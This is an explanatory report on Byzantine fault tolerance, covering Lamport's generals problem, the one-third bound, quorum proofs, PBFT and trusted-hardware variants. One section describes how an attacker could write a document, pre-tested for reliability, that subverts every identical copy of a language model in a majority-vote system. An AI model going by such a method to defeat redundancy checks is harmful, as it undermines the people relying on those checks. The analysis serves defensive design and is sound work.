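# Byzantine fault tolerance and redundancy against malicious components

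## Faulty components, replicas and the question about identical AI copies

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a system of computers to keep working correctly while some of them behave arbitrarily because of a broken part, a programming error or an attacker who controls them. It is a topic in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages. Engineers rely on it in the flight controls of airliners such as the Boeing 777 and in some blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose keepers need not trust one another.

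The usual, simpler way to make a system reliable is to run the same computation on three machines and take the answer that at least two of them give. Two machines are too few because when they disagree, nothing shows which one is wrong. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote that majority voting was the only way they knew to make a reliable computer without intrinsically reliable circuits. They applied this to every scale, from spare circuits that guard against the failure of one chip to spare computing sites that keep a missile defence system running after a nuclear attack on one of them.

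Replicas are computers or program copies that run the same service, so that if one fails the others can continue. By convention, n is the number of replicas and f is the largest number of faulty ones the design can withstand. For the two-out-of-three vote, n is 3 and f is 1. The number of replicas needed for a given f depends on what the faulty ones may do. In a crash fault, a component stops and sends nothing more. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, such as compute wrong results, send different messages to different peers or collude with other faulty components. In a university lecture, Marco Canini attributes such behaviour to software bugs, hardware failures and break-ins. He says standard protocols need 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashes. For Byzantine faults the usual figure is 3f + 1, which means more than two thirds of the replicas must work correctly.

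### A signal between 0 and 1

A component that still partly works is harder to tolerate than one that has stopped working, because voting relies on healthy replicas giving the same output. They do so only if they start from the same input, and each piece of input comes from a single physical device, such as a radar or a clock. If the device stops working, every replica receives nothing and can fall back on the same substitute. If it sends one value to some replicas and another to the rest, healthy replicas compute different answers, each correct for the value received, and there may be no majority.

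Replicas can get different values from a device even if they all read it over one shared wire. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that a faulty device can put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors will read as a 0 and others as a 1. The Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll explains the electronics in *Murphy Was an Optimist*. A receiver reads a voltage above one level as a 1 and a voltage below a second, lower level as a 0. In the band between the two levels, which Driscoll labels "1/2", the reading depends on the individual receiver's manufacturing tolerances, temperature and supply voltage, and on the fields from nearby signals. That band can be wider than the range for a proper 0 or a proper 1.

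The Space Shuttle had this problem. Its four main computers were supposed to produce matching outputs. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, at 12:12 GMT on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124, computer 4 disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with all the rest. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also disagreed with each other, so no two of the four matched. All four computers were healthy. The fault was in a unit that sent them data over a shared line, where a crack across a diode made it act as a capacitor. This made some of the bits in the unit's messages smaller than they should have been. The receiver in computer 4 was apparently the least sensitive and missed them first, and the other receivers began to miss them as the crack widened.

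The cracked diode made healthy computers look faulty to one another, whereas a dead unit would have looked dead to all four. In such a case, software that shuts out whichever computer loses the vote would shut out good machines. Driscoll concludes that without Byzantine fault tolerance "no amount of redundancy is enough". NASA more narrowly blames the design of the fault-handling algorithms, saying that four computers could have survived this fault if the algorithms had been right. No malice was involved, and Driscoll and his co-authors define a Byzantine fault for working engineers simply as one that "presents different symptoms to different observers".

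### State machine replication

Replicas can vote on the result of a single calculation, but most services also keep state from one request to the next. The balance in a bank's ledger, for example, depends on every deposit and withdrawal so far. State machine replication extends voting to such services. Every replica starts in the same state, receives the same requests in the same order and processes them with the same deterministic program. Correct replicas then stay identical, and whoever sent the request can compare their answers.

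Replicas must process the same requests in the same order. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars and two withdrawals, one of 80 and one of 50, arrive almost together. A replica that handles the 80 first pays it, refuses the 50 and ends with a balance of 20. A replica that handles the 50 first ends with a balance of 50. Neither is faulty, yet their balances differ. Most of the method's difficulty therefore lies in the protocol the replicas use to agree on one order, since some of them may be working against it.

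A program is deterministic if its current state and the incoming request together determine its next state and its answer. A program that reads its machine's clock or draws a random number is not deterministic. Two non-faulty replicas of it then diverge, and from outside the difference looks just like a fault. Designers can avoid this by choosing the time or the random number once and sending it to every replica as part of the request.

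Leslie Lamport, in his annotated list of writings, traces the state machine approach to his 1978 paper on clocks and the ordering of events. It is his most cited paper, but he says he has rarely met a reader who knew that it discussed state machines, and people have insisted to him that it doesn't. The paper assumed that processors never fail. A second paper that year dropped this assumption and was, to Lamport's knowledge, the first publication on arbitrary failures, including malicious ones. Fred Schneider's 1990 paper *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* described protocols for Byzantine faults and milder "fail-stop" faults, as well as ways to remove faulty components and restore repaired ones.

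### Timing, safety and liveness

When a peer is silent, it may have failed or its message may be late. Whether silence proves a fault depends on the network. In a synchronous network, delay has a known upper limit, so silence past the deadline proves a fault. Lamport and colleagues worked out this deadline. If a message takes at most μ to produce and deliver, and working clocks differ by at most τ, then a message due at time T on the sender's clock arrives by T + μ + τ on the receiver's. In an asynchronous network, delay has no limit, so waiting can never distinguish a failed peer from a slow one. In a partially synchronous network, delays may be arbitrary for a while but eventually come under a limit, though nobody knows beforehand when. Dedicated wires inside an aircraft come close to the synchronous case, while designers of internet services usually assume partial synchrony.

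Protocols are also described by their safety and liveness properties. *The Computer Science of Concurrency* (Lamport, 2015) explains that a safety property asserts that something bad never happens, and a liveness property asserts that something good must eventually happen. For a replicated service, safety means that it never makes a wrong decision, such as two correct replicas settling on different orders. Liveness means that it eventually reaches a decision. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other. An unplugged computer, for example, is safe because it never decides anything. Protocols for partially synchronous networks typically guarantee safety at all times, but liveness only once messages arrive promptly again.

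### From flight computers to generals

The subject grew out of aviation in the 1970s, when NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller margins of natural stability. Their safety would depend on computers, whereas the crew of an existing aircraft could take over from a failed computer or do without it. A team at SRI International, a research institute in California, set out to design a computer reliable enough for these airliners and named it SIFT, for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes how the machine ran each critical task on several ordinary minicomputers. Each processor could write only to its own memory, so a faulty one could not corrupt the others' data. Before using a result, a processor read the copies in the other memories and typically took a two-out-of-three vote.

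Slides from the University of Pisa give the target as a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour over a ten-hour flight. No test programme can confirm such a figure, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Wensley and colleagues therefore had to prove their claims mathematically. They could ignore only behaviour that they could prove to be improbable enough, so they had to plan for faults that "may seem unrealistically malicious".

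Their example was a set of three clocks. The processors had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another, and traditionally each clock would read all three and set itself to the middle value. Suppose that clock A runs slightly fast and its pulse comes at 100 microseconds, while clock B's comes at 104. Clock C is faulty and sends a degraded pulse, which A detects at 98 and B detects at 106. A is in the middle of the values it reads (98, 100, 104), so it makes no correction. B is also in the middle of its values (100, 104, 106) and makes no correction either. The two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. The team reported that no rule for three clocks can prevent this, but that it had an algorithm for four clocks that tolerates one faulty clock.

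Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the general result in 1980 in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Until then, Lamport recalls, people generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a faulty one. By his account, colleagues at SRI had formulated the problem before he arrived, Robert Shostak found the solution for four processors and the impossibility result, and Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults. Lamport added a version with digital signatures, which needs fewer processors, and made sure the paper got written.

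Lamport also thought the problem deserved a wider audience. He believed that Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about philosophers around a dinner table had become more famous than it merited because of its story, so he made up a story of his own. Several generals camp around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all attack or all retreat, but traitors among them may tell different generals opposite things. Lamport first made the generals Albanian because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanians to be around to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere, and Lamport moved the story to Byzantium. He has said that his main reason for writing *The Byzantine Generals Problem* was to give the problem its new name.

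Shostak told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the story did a lot to spread the work. Still, the work did not reach everyone who needed it. In 1997 John Morgan, who had worked at Boeing, wrote to Lamport that he had come across the papers in 1986 and that Boeing's passenger plane designers took them into account. But the people at Boeing who worked on military aircraft and the space station, and those at McDonnell Douglas, still did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

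Cost has also held the method back. Lamport and colleagues thought the expense was inherent and could be reduced only by assuming something about how components fail, for example that a computer may stop responding but will never give a wrong response. Many builders make such assumptions. *PBFT*, Harvard course notes on a well-known Byzantine protocol, recommends a narrower remedy for a particular class of failure where one exists.

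### When every replica reads the attacker's text

The proofs place no limit on what a faulty component does, so they cover a processor controlled by a saboteur as well as a cracked diode. Lamport and colleagues mention the saboteur explicitly. However, the proofs assume that no more than f replicas will fail at once, and someone has to justify that assumption for each system.

Wensley and colleagues assumed, on physical grounds, that hardware faults in different units of SIFT were uncorrelated. They estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, so the chance of two particular processors both failing in the same hour would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or one in a hundred million. A single cause that disabled both once in 10,000 hours would make the double failure ten thousand times more likely. To rule out such causes, the team isolated the units electrically and let the processors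 run slightly out of step, so that a brief disturbance would be less likely to spoil the same step of a task in all of them.

Copies of one AI model give no such grounds for confidence. Suppose a company runs seven copies of a language model, has each read an incoming document, and acts on the majority's recommendation. If an attacker takes over the servers of two copies, the theory applies with n = 7 and f = 2, and the other five copies outvote them. But the attacker could instead write the document. All seven copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and state machine replication ensures that they all read the same text, so a passage that subverts one copy is likely to subvert the rest. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the copies may not all fail together, but an attacker with access to the model can test passages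 in advance and keep one that works nearly every time.

The theory of Byzantine fault tolerance assumes that at most a certain fraction of the components is bad. How much of it still applies when the components are copies of one model and an attacker chooses the input they all read? If a malicious document corrupts all seven copies in a system, they vote unanimously for the wrong result. Adding an eighth copy wouldn't help, because it would read the same document. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has looked for ways in which copies of a model might make up for one another's failures. Some older techniques don't depend on a vote among identical machines, such as using deliberately dissimilar programs or splitting up an input so that no component reads all of it.

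## Why more than two thirds must be honest

If nothing restricts what bad components send, a system can tolerate them only if they make up less than one third of all its components. Pease and colleagues proved this limit for any kind of data and any number of components. The three clocks in the SIFT flight computer were the smallest example of it.

Lamport and colleagues restated the problem with a single sender. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and any of the n generals may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions, which they called the interactive consistency conditions:

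- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

IC1 is a form of agreement and IC2 a form of validity. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Lieutenants who always retreat satisfy IC1, and lieutenants who always obey the commander satisfy IC2. If several generals have information to contribute, each takes a turn as commander. The loyal generals then hold the same list of n values and can compute the same plan.

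In a computer system, the commander is whichever unit supplies an input, and the lieutenants are the processors that read it. The Space Shuttle unit with the cracked diode was a traitorous commander, and the four healthy computers were loyal lieutenants with no procedure for comparing what they had received from it.

In the basic version of the problem, messages are "oral", which means the sender has complete control over their contents. A lieutenant who passes on an order can therefore misreport it. The network is synchronous and delivers every message intact. The receiver knows who sent each message and can detect when one is missing. A lieutenant who receives no order treats the silence as an order to retreat.

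### Three generals and one traitor

Take a commander and two lieutenants, and suppose that some procedure satisfies IC1 and IC2 even if one of the three is a traitor.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has heard "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from his colleague. IC2 requires him to attack.

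Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal, tells Lieutenant 1 that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has now heard exactly what he heard when the commander was loyal, so he must again attack. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1, just as he would if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying. IC2 would require him to retreat in that case, so he retreats here too. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

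Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger armies by simulation. Suppose a procedure allowed six generals to cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. If one of the three is a traitor, he controls two of the simulated generals, which the procedure can handle by assumption. The simulated lieutenants played by loyal generals all settle on the same order, and the loyal generals obey it. This would solve the problem for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument applies to f traitors among 3f or fewer generals, because each of the three real generals plays at most f parts. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

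Settling for approximate agreement does not help. Suppose a procedure guaranteed only that loyal lieutenants would choose attack times within ten minutes of each other, and of the commander's time if he is loyal. The commander could use it to send an exact order by naming 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant with a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other what he decided and copies him, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants can't make opposite decisions, because their times differ by at most ten minutes. The approximate procedure would therefore solve the exact problem for three generals, which is impossible. This result matters to engineers because clocks and sensors only need to agree approximately.

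### From a sketch to a proof

Lamport and colleagues advised readers to be "very suspicious" of their own argument about three generals. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they knew of no field in which "informal reasoning is more likely to lead to errors". The argument is weak partly because it describes only a single exchange of messages. The lieutenants might question each other for a hundred rounds, and the argument asserts without proof that a traitor who lies consistently would still escape detection.

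Pease and colleagues had published the rigorous proof two years earlier. They described a whole run with a function that assigns a value to each chain of reports. For the chain *abc*, it gives the value that *b* told *a* it had heard from *c*. Chains can have any length, so the function covers an unlimited number of rounds. An honest processor passes on exactly what it heard.

They then divided the processors into groups A, B and C, each with at most f members, and constructed three runs:

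| Faulty group | Value held by C | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| B | v | A records v for C |
| A | v′ | B records v′ for C |
| C | C tells A it is v and B it is v′ | A and B record the same value for C |

The proof specifies every lie, chain by chain, so that A receives identical messages whether B or C is the faulty group, and B receives identical messages whether A or C is. When C is faulty, A therefore records v and B records v′, which contradicts the requirement that they match. Induction on the length of the chains shows that the lies never reveal that C is faulty, however many messages the processors exchange.

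Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, found an argument that avoids this bookkeeping. It starts with three programs, A, B and C, that supposedly reach agreement even when one of them is faulty. Each program has an input of 0 or 1, and if the honest programs all have the same input, they must decide on it. The argument then connects two copies of each program in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. The first three get the input 0 and the second three get the input 1.

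No program in the ring is faulty, but any two neighbours receive messages that they could also have received in a group of three whose faulty third member imitated the rest of the ring. Every neighbouring pair must therefore meet the guarantees of the supposed solution. The first B and the first C both started with 0, so they decide 0. The second A and the second B both started with 1, so they decide 1. But the first C and the second A are also neighbours, so they must agree, which contradicts their decisions of 0 and 1. The proof holds regardless of how the programs work or how many rounds they use.

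### Four generals

A fourth general makes the problem solvable. Lamport and colleagues called their procedure OM(m), for "oral messages", where m is the number of traitors (f in this report). In OM(1), the commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then has three values and follows the majority, or retreats if there is none.

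Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, while Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who tells the others that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 also receives "attack" twice and "retreat" once, so he attacks too, and IC2 holds despite the lie.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and tells Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. The lieutenants are loyal and report their orders truthfully to one another, so each has two attacks and one retreat, and all three attack. If the commander had sent three different values, such as three sensor readings, no value would have a majority and all three lieutenants would use the same default. In both cases they agree because they hold the same three values. If the values have an order, as clock times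 do, the lieutenants can use the median instead.

Two traitors require more than one round of relaying, because a traitorous lieutenant may give different listeners different accounts of what he heard. Relaying a value is therefore another generals problem, so in OM(f) each lieutenant acts as the commander in a smaller run, OM(f − 1), and sends the value he received to the other n − 2 lieutenants. If the original commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are. Since n is greater than 3f, n − 1 is greater than 3(f − 1), so by induction all the loyal lieutenants get the same value from each smaller run and end up with the same list.

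The case of a loyal commander needs a separate argument, because all f traitors may then be lieutenants, one more than OM(f − 1) is designed to tolerate. Lamport and colleagues proved that OM(m) still satisfies IC2 with k traitors if there are more than 2k + m generals. In the smaller runs, k = f and m = f − 1, so 2k + m = 3f − 1, and the n − 1 participants exceed this number. Each loyal lieutenant therefore gets the right value from every other loyal lieutenant, and loyal lieutenants are the majority.

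The procedure takes f + 1 rounds of messages. Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch showed that any solution may need that many. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. This comes to 6 messages for four generals and one traitor, 120 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors. Researchers later found algorithms whose message counts grow far more slowly.

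### Signed orders

The three-general proof depends on a lieutenant's ability to misreport what the commander told him, and signatures take that ability away. Lamport and colleagues assumed that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a message he has signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. They still allowed for traitors forging one another's signatures.

In the procedure SM(m), the commander signs his order and sends it to the lieutenants. When a lieutenant receives an order he has not seen before, he adds his signature and sends it to the lieutenants who have not signed it. Once no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same fixed rule to the set of orders he has collected.

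With three generals, a traitorous commander can still send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. But once the lieutenants exchange messages, each has both orders, signed by the commander. They apply the same rule to the same orders, so they take the same action. They also know the commander is a traitor, since nobody else could have signed both orders.

A traitor could still try to release a hidden order so late that only one loyal lieutenant learns of it. The rounds prevent this because, by the last one, an order must carry the signatures of f lieutenants as well as the commander's. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are traitors, so at least one of the signers is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone.

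Signed messages allow agreement with any number f of traitors, as long as there are at least f + 2 generals. With fewer, at most one general is loyal, so no two loyal generals need to agree. But in his comments on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures. He was presumably thinking of a whole machine, whose users have to take the majority of its processors' outputs. For example, if eight of ten generals are traitors, the two loyal ones can agree on what they heard, but the traitors can outvote them.

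Lamport also complains in those comments that engineers reject signed algorithms because cryptographic signatures require a lot of computation, although a system that faces only accidental faults doesn't need cryptography. For such systems, he and his co-authors had suggested a signature that takes much less computation, made by multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by chance, but an intelligent attacker could work out the secret number.

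### Quorums on a network without deadlines

Signed orders work only if a lieutenant knows when to stop waiting, and on the internet he doesn't. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, warn that an attacker can break a protocol that relies on deadlines for safety by delaying honest machines, which is generally easier than taking control of them. They derive the one-third bound for networks like the internet by counting replicas.

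Suppose a client writes a new value to a replicated service and later reads it back. Up to f of the n replicas may be faulty and never answer, so the service must be able to complete both the write and the read with only n − f replicas. The read may miss f of the replicas that took part in the write, so the two sets may share only n − 2f members. The f replicas that missed the write may have been honest but slow, in which case all f faulty replicas may be among the shared members. That leaves n − 3f honest replicas that have the new value and take part in the read. There must be at least one, so n must exceed 3f.

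With three replicas and one fault, a write might reach A and B, and a later read might reach B and C. If B is faulty, it can return the old value, and C, though honest, will return it too because it never saw the new one. With four replicas, the write and the read each reach three, so they share at least two, at least one of which is honest. The reader also needs a way to recognise the honest replica's answer as the newer one, for example a version number and a signature that the faulty replica can't forge.

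A quorum is a set of n − f replicas. In a system of 3f + 1 replicas, each quorum has 2f + 1 members and any two quorums share at least f + 1, so at least one shared member is honest. If honest replicas never endorse two different requests for the same place in the order, two quorums can't either. If replicas can only crash, none of them lies, so one shared member is enough. Two quorums always share at least n − 2f members, and for this to be at least 1, the system needs at least 2f + 1 replicas.

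Signatures don't lower the quorum bound. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) proved this in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* by dividing 3f replicas into groups P, Q and R of f members each. If R is dead and everyone else starts with 0, P and Q must eventually decide 0 without hearing from R. If P is dead and everyone else starts with 1, Q and R must decide 1. Now suppose that P starts with 0, R starts with 1 and Q is malicious. Q behaves towards P as if R were dead and all inputs were 0, and towards R as if P were dead and all inputs were 1. The network delays all messages between P and R until both groups have decided. P decides 0 and R decides 1, and Q never has to forge a signature because it signs all its messages in its own name.

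The one-third figure also depends on protecting safety and liveness equally. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, state the general rule for partially synchronous networks. A protocol can stay safe against attackers with less than a fraction α of the replicas, and live against attackers with less than a fraction β, exactly when α + 2β ≤ 1. If decisions need a quorum of 1 − β of the replicas, the protocol can continue while a fraction below β is silent. Any two quorums overlap in at least 1 − 2β of the replicas, and an attacker must control the whole overlap to get conflicting decisions through, so the protocol is safe if α ≤ 1 − 2β. Setting α and β equal gives one third. Operators who fear wrong decisions more than interruptions could choose α = 3/5 and β = 1/5 instead.

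### The impossibility result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

Under partial synchrony, messages eventually arrive within some time limit. A fully asynchronous system has no such limit, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol there can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. This holds even if no process lies and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly very late.

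The proof follows the system while both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. At least one starting position must be undecided like this. If none were, then changing the inputs one process at a time, from a start that leads to 0 to a start that leads to 1, would at some point flip the outcome by changing a single process's input. But if that process crashed immediately, the others could not know its input and would reach the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction.

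The next step in the proof is that an undecided system can always remain undecided for longer. Any message awaiting delivery can be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves both outcomes possible. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on a single step by one process. If that process stopped just then, the others could not tell whether it had taken the step, yet they would still have to decide. An adversary who controls only the timing can therefore deliver every message eventually and still prevent a decision forever.

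The theorem rules out only a guarantee of liveness under these conditions. A protocol can still guarantee safety, and a decision may still be likely in practice, since the network would have to keep up an unlucky schedule indefinitely to prevent one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson suggested assuming more about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1, which a protocol can achieve by making random choices. They also gave a protocol that always finishes if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later. Castro and Liskov assumed more about timing, and their protocol is live as long as delays don't grow faster than time itself indefinitely.

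### Trusted voters and trusted hardware

Schneider points out that only 2f + 1 replicas are needed if a trusted party outside them takes the majority of their outputs, since f + 1 of those outputs are correct. A client can do this by waiting for f + 1 identical answers. A client that miscounts is faulty, so correct replicas wouldn't help it anyway. For outputs that leave the computer system, Schneider gives the example of an aircraft wing flap with 2f + 1 actuators, which moves in the direction that most of them push.

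The smaller number doesn't contradict the larger one, because it applies when the order of requests is already settled, and settling that order without a trusted party is the generals problem. If a trusted program gives the document to the seven copies of a language model and counts their recommendations, the copies don't need to agree with one another. Four sound copies can then outvote three compromised ones, whereas the general bound allows for only two compromised copies.

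Other designs put a small trusted component inside each replica to prevent equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different peers. The component usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields a program even from the machine's operating system and administrator. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) describes the most popular version. For each message the replica submits, the component adds one to a counter and returns a signature that ties the message to the new count. A malicious replica therefore can't get different proposals for B and C both signed with the number 5. If it sends C the one numbered 6, C detects that number 5 is missing.

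With such counters, 2f + 1 replicas and quorums of f + 1 are enough. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) notes that two quorums may then share only one member, which may be faulty. But the counter stops that member from giving each quorum a different message under the same number. According to *DuoBFT* (2020), MinBFT, a protocol that uses trusted counters, needs one fewer replica and one fewer round of communication than Castro and Liskov's protocol to tolerate one fault.

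Researchers disagree on whether reducing the number of replicas to 2f + 1 is the best use of trusted hardware. A 2023 paper by Gupta and colleagues listed three limitations of protocols with 2f + 1 replicas and proposed using the hardware for speed instead. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) replied that both arguments were flawed and that the hardware is most worthwhile for matching the 2f + 1 replicas of crash-tolerant protocols.

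The lower number depends on the hardware being sound. *Fides* (2025), which presents another protocol with 2f + 1 replicas, assumes that the trusted part remains secure and leaves out most known attacks on it, arguing that other defences can deal with them. One such attack is a rollback, in which an attacker replaces the stored state with an older version. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that the environment protects a program only while it runs, so an attacker can do this undetected after a power cut. A counter restored in this way could sign a second message with the number 5. Replicas with the same make of processor may also share its flaws, so discovering one flaw could allow an attacker to defeat the protection in all of them.

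In practice, only some replicas may have trusted hardware. *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026) models such mixed systems as a range, from the ordinary Byzantine setting, where no replica has it, to systems where every replica does.

The table gives the smallest number of replicas for each set of assumptions.

| Faults and assumptions | Replicas needed | For f = 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash faults that other replicas can detect | f + 1 | 2 | Schneider |
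| Crash faults, partial synchrony | 2f + 1 | 3 | Dwork and colleagues |
| Byzantine faults, synchronous network, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | Pease and colleagues |
| Byzantine faults, synchronous network, signed messages (agreement only) | f + 2 | 3 | Lamport and colleagues |
| Byzantine faults, requests already in an agreed order, trusted voter | 2f + 1 | 3 | Schneider |
| Byzantine faults, partial synchrony, signed or unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | Dwork and colleagues |
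| Byzantine faults, partial synchrony, sound trusted hardware in every replica | 2f + 1 | 3 | Bessani and colleagues |
| Any fault, fully asynchronous network, deterministic protocol with guaranteed decision | impossible | impossible | Fischer, Lynch and Paterson |

### A guarantee for the worst case

The one-third bound covers every possible attacker, including one who knows the protocol, coordinates all the faulty replicas and picks the worst moment for each message. With 3f replicas or fewer, every protocol has some attack that defeats it, but real faults may never follow that attack. In the three-general example, a traitorous lieutenant who relays the order truthfully does no harm. Schneider notes that a system might keep working after more failures than it was built for, though nobody can guarantee it. The theorem is therefore compatible with reports that groups of AI agents still reached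 good answers when more than a third of their members were malicious.

A system with enough replicas to meet the bound can also fail, because the theorem doesn't give the probability that more than f of them are faulty. Suppose each replica has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty at a given moment, independently of the others. The chance of more than one faulty replica in a system of four is about 0.06 per cent, and the chance of more than two in a system of seven is about 0.003 per cent. If the 1 per cent comes from a single cause that affects every replica, the chance of having too many faulty replicas is 1 per cent whether the system has four, seven or a hundred. Castro and Liskov see little benefit in any replication technique when the replicas' failures are strongly correlated, and they acknowledge that theirs cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas at the same time.

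## How a replicated service works while some replicas attack it

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT ("Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance"), uses quorums to run a whole service. It grew out of an earlier protocol from Liskov's group that handled only crashes. In the earlier protocol, one replica, the leader, numbers each request, and the others process them in that order. As Liskov explains in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2010), the others can accept an honest leader's numbering without checking it. A malicious leader could give the same number to two different requests, and each of its messages would look correct by itself. PBFT therefore makes the replicas compare the messages they received from the leader before they act on them.

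### One request and four replicas

Suppose a service runs on four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, and at most one is faulty. The protocol moves through numbered periods called views, which the replicas take turns leading. Replica 0 leads view 0, replica 1 leads view 1, and so on. The service keeps a bank account holding 100 dollars, and a client asks to withdraw 80.

1. The client sends the request with a timestamp, which keeps the replicas from executing it twice.
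2. In the pre-prepare phase, the leader gives the request the next free number, say 7. It sends the other replicas this number and a digest, a short fingerprint of the request.
3. In the prepare phase, each of the other replicas checks that the request is genuine and that it has not accepted a different request as number 7 in this view. It then tells all the replicas that it accepts the assignment.
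4. In the commit phase, a replica that has matching messages from three replicas, counting the leader and itself, tells all the others that it has them.
5. A replica with three matching commit messages, again counting its own, executes the request once it has executed numbers 1 to 6. It sends the result to the client, which accepts a result when two replicas have sent the same one.

The prepare phase prevents a leader from getting two requests accepted under one number. Suppose replica 0 is malicious and tells replicas 1 and 2 that number 7 is the withdrawal of 80, but tells replica 3 that it is a withdrawal of 50. The first request can collect three supporters (replicas 0, 1 and 2), but the second can collect only two (replicas 0 and 3). For both to reach three, two replicas would have to support both requests, and only one replica is faulty. Castro and Liskov call a quorum's matching messages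 a certificate.

The commit phase is there in case the leader changes. Suppose replica 1 executed the withdrawal as soon as it had a certificate, and then lost its connection before any other replica had one. A new leader would not know of a certificate for number 7 and might give that number to the withdrawal of 50. Three commit messages show replica 1 that at least two honest replicas have the certificate. A new leader has to hear from three of the four replicas, so at least one of those two will tell it about the certificate.

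The client needs only f + 1 matching replies, here two, because at least one must come from an honest replica, and honest replicas reply only after the request has passed through every phase. PBFT also has a faster mode in which replicas execute a request when they send their commit messages, without waiting to receive three. The client must then wait for three matching replies. If it accepted two, one could come from the faulty replica, so only one honest replica would be known to have the certificate, and the next leader might not receive a message from that replica.

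### Replacing a malicious leader

A malicious leader can also do nothing. Each replica therefore starts a timer when it is waiting to execute a request. If the timer runs out, the replica stops taking part in the current view and reports its certificates in a view-change message. The next leader collects these messages from three replicas, itself included, and works out which requests must keep their numbers. It announces the result with the evidence, so the other replicas can repeat the calculation. If they get a different result, they move on to the leader after that.

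The new leader keeps the request that has a certificate, even if most of the reports it collects name a different one. Suppose replica 1 has executed the withdrawal of 80 as number 7 and now becomes leader. Replica 3 truthfully reports that the old leader assigned number 7 to the withdrawal of 50, and malicious replica 0 claims the same. Counting replica 1's own report, two of the three favour the withdrawal of 50, but only the withdrawal of 80 has a certificate, so it remains number 7. If a quorum reports no certificate for some number, the leader fills the gap with a request that does nothing.

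With digital signatures, any replica can check a certificate. The full version of PBFT mostly uses message authentication codes instead, which take much less computation. Two machines share a secret key, and the sender uses it to compute a short tag for each message. Only those two machines can check the tag, so replicas have to vouch for one another's view-change messages.

A single faulty replica cannot force a view change by requesting one, because at least f + 1 replicas must make the request. It can cause one when it is the leader, but the rotation allows at most f faulty leaders in a row. Replicas double their timeout after each failed view, so a non-faulty leader eventually has enough time to finish, unless network delays keep growing faster than the timeouts.

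Replicas keep their logs short by comparing digests of their state at regular intervals, for example every 128 requests. When a quorum of replicas has matching digests, they can discard the older messages.

### The measured cost

Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system on PBFT that supports NFS, a standard protocol for reading and writing files over a network. They used two benchmarks to compare it with an unreplicated but otherwise identical version and with the NFS server in Linux. The Andrew benchmark imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files, and PostMark imitates the load on an internet provider's mail, news and shopping servers.

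| Workload, four replicas | Compared with the unreplicated version | Compared with Linux |
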